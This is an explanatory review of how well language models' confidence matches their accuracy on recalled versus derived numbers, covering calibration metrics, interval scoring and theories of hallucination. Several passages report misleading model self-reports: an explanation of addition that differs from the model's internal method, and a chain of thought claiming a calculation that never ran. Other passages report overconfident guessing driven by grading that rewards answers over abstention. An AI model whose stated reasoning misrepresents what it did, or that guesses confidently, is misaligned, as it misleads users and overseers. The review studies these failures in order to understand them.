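# Calibration of language models on numbers they derive and numbers they recall

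## Recalled, calculated and estimated numbers, and how calibration is measured

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Much of that text consists of numbers, such as populations, prices, drug doses and the results of sums. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence in such answers matches how often they are correct. If a model gives a thousand answers with 90% confidence in each and about 900 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 700 are correct, it is overconfident.

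Studies of calibration usually pool all of a model's answers on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. But a model may recall a number, calculate it from figures in the question, or estimate it by combining guesses. If "90% confident" is reliable in one of these cases, it may not be in the others.

### Three kinds of number

A *recalled number* is one the model states from memory of its training text, such as the height of Mount Everest, 29,029 feet. A *calculated number* follows exactly from inputs that the question supplies or that are certain, as 21 follows from (7 − 4) × 7. An *estimated number* depends on uncertain inputs. For example, estimating the total weight of the ants on Earth requires guessing how many ants there are and what an average ant weighs. Calculated and estimated numbers together make up the *derived figures*.

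Real questions often combine recall, calculation and estimation. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested models on Fermi problems, which ask for an answer to the nearest power of ten. One question asks how much force, in newtons, acts on a tennis ball served at 120 miles per hour. Converting the given speed to 54 metres per second is pure calculation. The mass of the ball, about 58 grams, must be recalled. Most people would have to guess how long the ball stays on the strings, and a reasonable guess is five thousandths of a second. Mass times speed divided by time gives about 620 newtons, and the answer key has 10³. Misremembering the mass would distort the result just as a bad guess about the contact time would, and a reader who saw only "about 600 newtons" could not tell which error had occurred.

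### Why the route is hard to see from outside

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This pretraining is how both facts and worked sums get into the model. Instruction tuning then trains the model on example dialogues, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Many models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs. For mathematics, the reward is often 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. Models often write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.

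Recall and calculation draw on pretraining text in different ways. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised the probability of two Cohere models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. (The Everest question and the sum above are theirs.) They then read through the 500 most influential documents for each question. These documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. The mathematical answers were influenced mainly by text that demonstrated a method, such as code for finding a slope, and the same documents tended to be influential for every question of the same type.

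Those problems were simple, though, and the models could solve them reliably. On well-known problems, what looks like calculation can be recall. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular benchmark. The model reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark that appeared after Qwen's release, Qwen's figures were 0% and 2%. A model can't calculate the answer to a problem whose end is missing, so Qwen must have recalled most of its correct answers on MATH-500.

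Even when a model has not memorised an arithmetic problem and its answer, it may not calculate the answer the way people are taught to at school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of Llama 3 and some older open models as they completed prompts like "226 − 68 =". They found many small rules, each carried out by a single unit of the network, rather than a general procedure for subtraction or a stored table of results. One unit, for instance, raises the probability of every result between 150 and 180 when the answer lies in that range. The model produces the right answer because enough of these rules overlap on it.

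Asking a model how it got a number doesn't reliably reveal the method it used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One internal path computes the rough size of the sum while another determines the last digit. When a user asks for an explanation, however, the model gives the textbook method of carrying the 1. A written chain of thought may not be reliable either. When a user asked for the cosine of a large number, the model's written reasoning sometimes included a claim to have run a calculation, but Anthropic could find no trace of that calculation inside the model.

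Conversely, a statistic that looks recalled may be a reconstruction. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model without web access, for quarterly American economic data going back to the Second World War. Its figures for unemployment and consumer price inflation were fairly close to the truth. For growth in gross domestic product, it tracked booms and recessions but missed most of the swings from quarter to quarter, and its figures resembled a blend of the first published value and the later revisions, regardless of which the prompt requested. The prompts ran to 2027, well past the end of the training data, and the model produced numbers for those quarters too. Nothing in such a series marks which figures are recalled, which are smoothed and which are forecast. The same problem affects facts other than numbers. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues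 (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model can place Astrid Lindgren's birth in Sweden because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) show formally that once a model has seen the outcomes in training, its forecasts alone cannot reveal whether it is using skill or memory. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and judge whether quarterly growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later quarters covered by its training data. For quarters beyond its training data, it was right 40% of the time.

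Despite their result, experimenters can still choose questions whose answers cannot have been in the training text. Wu and colleagues did this by generating random arithmetic expressions. Qwen's accuracy on these fell steadily as the number of steps grew, as one would expect from real computation. But most experiments on confidence use standard benchmarks. In those experiments, "recalled" and "calculated" describe what the question demands, and the experimenter has to assume that the model produced its answer that way.

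### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model is calibrated, under the definition in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), if a share *p* of its answers with confidence *p* is right, for every value of *p*. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A model can have any of these without the others, so a single number is seldom enough to judge how far to trust its confidence.

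The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 20 answers. It states 90% confidence in twelve, of which nine are right, and 50% confidence in the other eight, of which four are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 in the first group and zero in the second. The ECE is therefore (12/20) × 0.15 + (8/20) × 0 = 0.09.

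The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The AUROC, the standard measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 20 answers above have a Brier score of 0.226 and an AUROC of 0.63.

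Suppose a second model gets the same 13 out of 20 answers right but assigns 65% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, since its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is 0.2275, almost the same as the first model's. The second model is therefore better if judged by ECE alone, although the first is more useful for finding errors.

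A model's ratings can also be poorly calibrated but still carry some information about which answers are right. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its answers to logic problems after solving them, and its ratings had a very high ECE of 0.472 but an AUROC of 0.695. Poor calibration is easier to fix than a low AUROC. Lowering every rating by a fixed rule can bring the average rating into line with accuracy, but no rule that preserves the order of the ratings can improve the AUROC.

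### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers measure a model's confidence in an answer in three main ways. *Token probabilities* are the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer as it generates them. *Stated confidence* is a probability or range the model writes out. *Agreement confidence* is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Samples can differ because a model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities.

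Token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording. As Lin and colleagues note, a claim with many paraphrases may give each paraphrase a low probability even when the model is certain of the claim. The probability of a single number may likewise be split among "1,000", "one thousand" and "10³". Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, that change alone reversed whether token or stated confidence had the lower ECE.

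In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B forms an internal signal of confidence at the line break just after its answer and uses it later, when it writes its confidence rating. They tested the model mainly on trivia questions, without a chain of thought. When they transplanted the signal from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one, the stated rating dropped. The signal also explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, so stated confidence is not only the token probability put into words.

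In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared several confidence measures on the same 99 trivia questions. They had the model state its confidence together with its answer. For P(True), they showed the model its answer in a second prompt and asked how likely it was to be correct. For agreement, they sampled three more answers and counted how many matched the original.

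| Model | Source of confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated with the answer | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash | P(True) | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated with the answer | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | P(True) | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

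For DeepSeek, agreement has half the ECE of P(True) but is much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so the ranking of methods depends on the measure even when the questions and answers are the same. These figures cover only recall, and they are fragile because DeepSeek made nine errors and Sonnet eight, so each AUROC depends on the ratings of eight or nine wrong answers. Grading errors can also distort calibration results, because a correct answer given with high confidence but marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Automatic matching at first marked several correct answers as wrong, and correcting these by hand and dropping one disputed question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 91%.

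### Confidence in a number needs a tolerance

Numeric answers are even harder to grade, because someone must first decide how close an answer has to be to count as correct. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised a benchmark of factual questions whose grading instructions had required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure. Under that rule, a model that put the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 at 2,111,532 was wrong, because the answer key has 2,111,578. The new version sets an acceptable range for each numeric question. Small counts must match exactly, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. Adding these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4.

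Other benchmarks use different tolerances. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) accepts any number within 15% of the reference. *MedPhysBench* (2026), which sets calculations from medical physics, uses bands between 0.2% and 5%. To choose a band for each problem, *MedPhysBench* varied the inputs by up to 0.05%, measured how much the answer changed, and took the tightest band that allowed for this change and for rounding. These bands can still miss mistakes. In one class of problems on calibrating a radiation beam, a solver could leave out either of two required correction factors and the final answer would always pass.

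The tolerance for counting an answer as correct affects measured calibration. If a model puts 90% confidence on an answer that is 3% off, that answer contributes 0.01 to the Brier score under a 5% tolerance and 0.81 under a 1% tolerance. If an experimenter requires calculated numbers to be exact but accepts estimates within a factor of three, a difference in calibration between the two may be due entirely to the difference in tolerance.

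### Intervals and the interval score

Asking the model for an interval removes the need to choose a tolerance. The experimenter fixes a probability, such as 90%, called the *nominal level*, and the model gives a lower and an upper bound that should contain the true value with that probability. *Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and a calibrated model's coverage matches the nominal level. *Sharpness* is how narrow the intervals are.

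Coverage by itself is easy to game. A model could answer nine questions out of ten with a range from zero to infinity and the tenth with a range that is certain to miss, and its 90% intervals would have exactly 90% coverage. Coverage is also something an analyst can add afterwards, by widening the intervals by an amount learned from questions with known answers (conformal recalibration). A useful measure therefore has to charge for width as well as for misses. The interval score, or Winkler score, does so. For an interval from *l* to *u*, a true value *y* and a nominal level of 1 − α, it is

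$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(l - y)\ \text{if } y < l, \qquad S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(y - u)\ \text{if } y > u,$$

and simply the width *u* − *l* if the truth lies inside. Lower is better. Because raw widths would let questions about billions swamp questions about dozens, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, apply the score to logarithms. In base 10 the unit is then one order of magnitude, and the *order-of-magnitude error* of a single estimate is the difference between its logarithm and that of the true value. The 15% tolerance of *NuclearQAv2* comes to about 0.06 on this scale.

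Suppose a 90% interval runs from 5 to 6 (100,000 to 1 million) and the true value is 6.5 (about 3.2 million). α is 0.10, so 2/α is 20. The interval's width is 1 and the true value is 0.5 above the upper bound, so the score is 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 11. A wider interval from 4.5 to 6.6 (about 32,000 to 4 million) contains the true value, so its score is its width, 2.1. If the true value had been 5.5, the narrow interval would have had the better score, 1 compared with 2.1.

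Because of the factor of 20, a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an honest 90% interval. Raising the upper bound by a small amount *d* always adds *d* to the penalty, but removes 20*d* whenever the truth lies above the bound. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the truth has more than a 1 in 20 chance of lying above the bound. The same holds at the lower end, so the best interval leaves a 5% chance on each side.

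A model can have better coverage than another but a worse interval score. In the forecasting tests of Qin and Andriushchenko, the 90% intervals of GPT-5.4 covered 75.3% of outcomes and those of GPT-5.1 covered 74.6%, but GPT-5.1 had the clearly better interval score. Scores at different nominal levels are not comparable, because the penalty for a miss is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the interval at 90%, and 200 times that distance at 99%. When Epstein and colleagues moved GPT-4o-mini from 90% to 99% intervals, its coverage barely changed (63% and 64%), but its average score rose from 28 to 238, nearly all of it because of the larger penalty.

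Interval scores still depend on the answer key being correct. The test set of Epstein and colleagues asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and its key gives 10¹³. The state is about 46,000 square miles and a penny is three quarters of an inch across, so the answer is roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ pennies, or 14.5 on the logarithmic scale. A model that calculated this correctly and gave a 90% interval from 14 to 15 would be marked as a miss and score 1 + 20 × 1 = 21.

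## Theories of why confidence should differ between recall and reasoning

The pretraining objective does not measure whether repeated samples of an answer agree as often as they should, but there is a theoretical reason to expect pretraining to calibrate confidence based on this agreement. The same reasoning predicts where calibration should fail. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple developed this theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) and tested it on both trivia and mathematics.

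### Calibration as a by-product of pretraining

The account begins by grouping a model's answers by meaning. Asked when the Eiffel Tower opened, a model might write "1889", "It opened in 1889" or "1887". The first two belong in one group and the third in another. Sampling many answers and counting how many fall in each group turns the model into a classifier, with a probability for each group. The model's confidence is the largest group's share of the samples. This is a form of agreement confidence, except that the experimenter grades the most common answer rather than any single reply.

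Now take all the questions on which a model puts 70% on its largest group, and suppose that this group is right only 60% of the time. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose the model scaled down every answer in the largest group by the same factor, so that the group's total fell to 60% and the total for all other answers rose from 30% to 40%. Its average loss per question would change by

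$$-\left(0.6\,\ln\frac{0.60}{0.70} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.40}{0.30}\right) \approx -0.023$$

Wording does not affect this calculation, because the scaling does not change the relative probabilities of "1889" and "It opened in 1889". If the largest group had been right 70% of the time, any such scaling would have increased the loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model's confidence in its most common answers is perfectly calibrated if and only if the loss can't be reduced by raising or lowering the probability of the largest group of answers by an amount that depends only on that group's share. The theorem holds for any way of grouping the answers. To apply it to real models, they assume, following earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues, that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is weaker than assuming the model is as good as it could be,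 and it is plausible for language models because developers watch the loss closely during pretraining, but it has been only partially proved.

### Why the model must foresee its own answer

Whether the adjustment is easy to learn depends on how the model writes. It can't rescale a whole answer in one go, because it picks one token at a time. Working through the algebra, the adjusted probability of each possible next token is

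$$p'(\text{token}) \propto p(\text{token})\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\,g(\text{token})\bigr]$$

Here *m* is the factor applied to the largest group before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1 (about 0.64 in the example), and *g* is the chance that the answer falls in that group if the model writes this token next. If each year is a single token, opening with "1889" settles the answer, so *g* is 1 and the adjustment cuts that token's probability by a seventh. For "1887", *g* is 0 and the probability rises by a third. Opening with "It" gives no information about the year, so *g* stays at 0.7 and the probability of "It" does not change. The model can make the correction when it reaches the year.

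The model therefore needs information about the size of its largest group, since *m* depends on it, and about how each possible token shifts the odds. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with this information needs only a small extra circuit to make the correction. Their proof shows that the correction is easy to represent, but not that training will produce it. For experiments, they simplify the requirement to the condition that the model can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed across the groups. For example, a model that would answer 1887 in half of its samples must be able to predict that proportion, but not whether 1887 is correct.

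A chain of thought breaks this condition. In one of their example problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. On a harder problem of the same type, a model that reasons in writing has to write out the steps before it can determine its final answer. It also can't correct its confidence at the end. Suppose the reasoning has led to 72 and the model gives that token a probability of 99%. The adjustment that lowered 70% to 60% would lower 99% to only 98.5%. To change how often it reaches 72 across many samples, the model would have to adjust its choice between lines of reasoning earlier, before it can predict which answer each one leads to.

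Some studies have looked for this foresight by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe for the final answer did no better than chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, and was 85.7% accurate one token before. With a different model and task, however, the final answer was readable much earlier. In the example traces in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), probe accuracy jumps partway through the reasoning. Predicting success may be easier than predicting the answer. For models that pass their activations repeatedly through the same layers, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that predicted after 48 tokens whether the eventual answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.758, although only 45 of the 412 answers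 were wrong. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work by Cencerrado and colleagues in which a probe read before the first token could predict success on trivia but did less well on mathematics. Foresight seems to be a matter of degree, so calibration should weaken gradually as reasoning gets longer and less predictable.

### Tests on trivia and mathematics

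Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematical problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-style problems). They took up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled 50 answers per question. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or (on the mathematical sets only) a chain of thought. They measured calibration with a smoothed ECE.

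Base models, which have only been pretrained, were well calibrated in nearly every test without a chain of thought. This held for models with under a billion parameters as well as the largest ones, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. It also held on mathematics, which matters most for comparing recall and derivation. When a base model had to answer a word problem without reasoning first, the share of its samples that gave the most common answer was a good guide to how often that answer was right. The same models became miscalibrated on the same problems when they could reason first.

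Some of these immediate answers may be recalled rather than calculated, since Qwen had memorised MATH-500 problems, which come from the same benchmark as the seeds for OpenMathInstruct-2. But memory is unlikely to explain the whole result, which also holds for Llama models. Some Qwen models also wrote out reasoning when told to give only the answer, so Nakkiran and colleagues discarded any reply with more than 15 characters on its first line.

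With a chain of thought, base models were underconfident. On GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right, but often no more than a modest majority of samples gave it. Suppose 35 of 50 samples give the correct total, 72, and the other 15 give a range of wrong totals. Confidence is then 70%, but if the most common answer is right on nearly every such question, accuracy is close to 100%. The 70% is too low as a measure of confidence in the most common answer, but it is accurate for a user who reads a single reply, since 70% of the replies are right.

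Tuned models, which have had instruction tuning and often reinforcement learning, were frequently miscalibrated in all three styles, and usually overconfident. With a chain of thought, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The theory does not predict either direction, because it explains only why models would be calibrated under certain conditions and does not cover what happens without them.

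The theory predicts which kinds of tuning should harm calibration. Training on example dialogues uses the same loss as pretraining, so the argument still applies, but it doesn't extend to training that rewards preferred answers, which uses a different loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained on example dialogues, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The third was clearly miscalibrated, and the first two were better calibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it separates the effects of the two stages of tuning, which comparisons of base and finished models cannot do.

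A direct test of the foresight condition used Qwen2.5 base models, each with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be trained while the original model stays fixed. The adapter was trained to produce the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, without the reasoning in between. The closer the adapter came to the model's real distribution of answers on 2,000 unseen GSM8K questions, the better calibrated the model was. Both the match and the calibration were poor in the chain-of-thought runs and in the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The test has 15 points (five model sizes and three answer styles) from one model family and one dataset, and much of the pattern is the gap between chain of thought and the other two styles. The smallest model's sentence answers are therefore stronger evidence for the condition, because they were badly calibrated even without chain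 of thought, as the model's poor foresight would predict.

If the theory is right, calibration depends on whether the model can foresee its answer, not on whether it recalls or derives it. Agreement among the model's answers should therefore be trustworthy for a sum it can do in one step, but might not be for a fact it reaches only by working through dates and names. The experiments support the first prediction but leave the second open, because Nakkiran and colleagues did not try a chain of thought on the factual questions. They also measured only agreement, so their results do not show how confidence stated in words would behave. They expect the theory to fail on questions unlike the training text, or where that text is systematically wrong, as with popular misconceptions.

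A model can estimate its confidence before it starts reasoning, so it also matters when the estimate is made. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates how often the model would solve the problem over many attempts, from confidence after reasoning, which estimates whether the particular answer it reached is correct. The two are nearly the same for a number recalled at once, but can differ widely for one that takes a page of working.

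### Arbitrary and systematic facts

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) make an older argument about how often even a calibrated model should be wrong. They distinguish *systematic* facts, which follow from rules a model can learn, from *arbitrary* facts, which do not. For example, that 572 is less than 120,523 is a systematic fact, while someone's birthday or what they ate for lunch last Tuesday is an arbitrary one.

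Suppose that 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear there exactly once. This share is a good estimate of the chance that the next such statement would give a birthday missing from the text, according to a rule from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Facts that appear only once were nearly left out of the text, so their frequency indicates how many were left out. If a model imitates the text faithfully, about 20% of the birthdays it states should then be for people whose birthdays it has never seen. It has no way to tell each person's true date from the 364 false ones, so about a fifth of its statements about birthdays will be false, even if the training text contains no errors.

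Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend this to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, *N* is the number of examples and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays *E* is 364. With *s* = 20% and a billion examples, the second and third terms come to about half a percentage point each, so the error rate is at least 18.9% minus δ. The reason for expecting a small δ after pretraining is close to the argument of Nakkiran and colleagues: if the model gave too much or too little total weight to the statements it considers likely, rescaling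 them would reduce its loss.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which errors depended on the share of facts seen once and on miscalibration, although the strength of each effect varied a lot with the model and the data. Miao and Kearns also reduced errors by deliberately miscalibrating a model so that it concentrated on the facts it had learned well. So the bound applies to models that faithfully imitate text, and a developer can avoid it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never make an error if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else.

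The bound does not show whether a model is overconfident. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates is wrong nearly every time, but its samples also almost never agree, which correctly indicates that the guesses are unreliable. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (the true date is in autumn). The disagreement showed that the replies could not be trusted, although each one alone looked like a recalled fact.

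For systematic facts, Kalai and Vempala find no such statistical reason for error. A model that has learned the rule for addition can add numbers it has never seen together. But real models get calculations wrong, and later work by Kalai and colleagues adds causes unrelated to rare facts. One is that a model may be badly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly found one. The patchwork of arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found looks like another poor fit. A second cause is that some problems, such as breaking strong encryption, are too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

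Errors in derived numbers and errors in recalled numbers call for different remedies. A model can fix a miscount by reasoning more, because the question contains everything it needs. If a birthday was never in the training text, more reasoning won't help and the model needs an outside source. Without one, it should say that it does not know.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train models to say "I don't know" to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field grades models works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. They examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The nine include tests of mathematics and programming as well as knowledge, so the incentive should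 affect calculated numbers as much as recalled ones.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA in the published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong on more than three quarters of them. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

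One test gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models of late 2025, the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with the scoring rule written into the prompt. When a wrong answer loses 3 points, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. With a 9-point penalty, the chance must be above 90%. All four models had negative average scores at both penalties, so they would have done better by never answering. With the 3-point penalty, fewer than 75% of the answers they chose to give were right, so they were overconfident about recalled facts even though the prompt stated the penalty.

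Developers who measure only accuracy might reject a simple remedy. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers conflicted. On the questions without a stated scoring rule, this reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but it raised the model's score from 0.05 to 0.28 when they deducted a point for each error.

Rewarding accuracy can also inflate agreement confidence, in a way the argument about abstention doesn't cover. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer in 70% of samples and another in 30%, and these are also the probabilities that each answer is right. A single sample is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Always giving the first answer would raise this to 70%, so training that rewards right answers pushes the model towards doing so. Its samples would then agree 100% of the time but be right only 70% of the time. This fits the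 overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in tuned models.

Grading is a less clear explanation for inflated confidence stated in words. If a benchmark scores a correct answer the same with or without "I'm not sure", a model has no reason to leave the hedge out. Yet models tend to do so. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. The incentive to guess explains why models give those answers, but their tone needs a further explanation, such as imitation of confident prose or human raters' preference for it.

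### Predictions for the three kinds of number

| Number | Semantic calibration (Nakkiran and colleagues) | Arbitrary facts (Kalai and Vempala) | Grading (Kalai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | Base models calibrated when they answer at once | Frequent errors on facts seen once in training, few forced errors on common ones | Guesses in place of "I don't know" |
| Calculated at once | Base models calibrated, even if often wrong | No statistical reason for error | Guesses, as for recall |
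| Calculated by chain of thought | No reason to expect calibration, direction unknown | No statistical reason for error | Guesses, as for recall |
| Estimated | Calibrated if the model can foresee the rough size of its answer | Errors enter through rarely mentioned inputs | Guesses, and no credit for a near miss |

The first two columns can both be right, even though one gives reason to trust calculated numbers and the other gives reason to doubt them, because the first is about calibration and the second is about accuracy. A model that reasons through a problem may be right far more often than one that answers at once, yet the agreement among its answers may be a worse guide to its accuracy.

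There is a similar confusion about tuning. Kalai and colleagues write that a well-behaved finished model should be poorly calibrated, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues describe the loss of calibration through tuning as damage. Kalai and colleagues mean that the model should stop imitating how often statements occur in text, because this imitation requires it to make up birthdays it does not know. A model that abstains whenever it does not know is miscalibrated by that standard, but its stated confidence can still be calibrated in the ordinary sense.

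The conflict over tuned models that reason is more substantial. If grading pushes models to guess, they should be overconfident on calculated numbers too. They were overconfident on the competition-style problems in OpenMathInstruct-2 but underconfident on GSM8K. However, GSM8K is a weak test of the grading theory because a model whose most common answer is nearly always right has almost no room to be overconfident. The competition-style problems leave more room. Neither theory alone predicts both results.

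Estimated numbers fit all three theories least well. Fifty attempts at a Fermi problem might give fifty different figures, and exact matching would then give each one a confidence of 2%. The theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues allows any grouping of answers, including by power of ten, and a base model may well predict that its answer will be in the hundreds and not the thousands, but they did not test this. *Innovation* (2026) sets out the assumption behind the argument about arbitrary facts, which is that the model has no reliable signal beyond its training text that separates true statements from false ones. That is reasonable for a birthday but not for the mass of a tennis ball, which a model could estimate to within a factor of two from facts about other balls. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework treats all errors alike, so an estimate that is 5% off counts the same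 as one that is off by a factor of a thousand.

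## How uncertain inputs should widen the range around a derived figure

The rules scientists use for combining measurement errors give the width that the range around a derived figure should have. If a model has a calibrated 90% range for every input and combines the inputs with the right formula, the 90% range for the result can be calculated from the input ranges, and the model should state a range that wide.

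The range can be narrower than the inputs alone would justify if the model also has direct information about the result, such as a partly recalled published total.

### Errors add on the logarithmic scale

Someone who overestimates two inputs by 20% each overestimates their product by 44%, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. If a figure *Y* is a constant *c* times several inputs *X*, each raised to a power *p*, then

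$$\log Y = \log c + \sum_i p_i \log X_i$$

An input's power in the formula is 1 if it multiplies the result and −1 if it divides it. A ball's volume depends on the cube of its diameter, so if the diameter is off by a factor of 2, the volume is off by a factor of 8.

The usual rule for combining the errors comes from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide by an international committee on measurement standards. On the logarithmic scale it reads

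$$\sigma_Y^2 = \sum_i p_i^2\,\sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,r_{ij}\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_j$$

Here σ*ᵢ* is the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of input *i*, and *r* is the correlation between the errors of two inputs, from −1 to 1. The second sum contains the covariance terms, which are zero when the errors are independent.

If the errors follow a bell curve on this scale, a 90% range extends 1.64 standard deviations to each side. That multiple is the same for the inputs and the result, so the half-widths of the ranges can replace the standard deviations in the formula.

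### A worked example

Suppose someone estimates how much water a town uses for showers in a day. They guess that the town has 50,000 residents who each take 0.8 showers a day, and that a shower lasts 8 minutes and uses 10 litres a minute. The product is 3.2 million litres. They are 90% sure that each guess is within a factor of 2, meaning that the true value lies between half and twice the guess.

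A factor of 2 is 0.301 in base-10 logarithms. With four independent errors, the half-width for the product is √(4 × 0.301²) = 0.602, which is a factor of 4. The 90% range therefore runs from 0.8 to 12.8 million litres.

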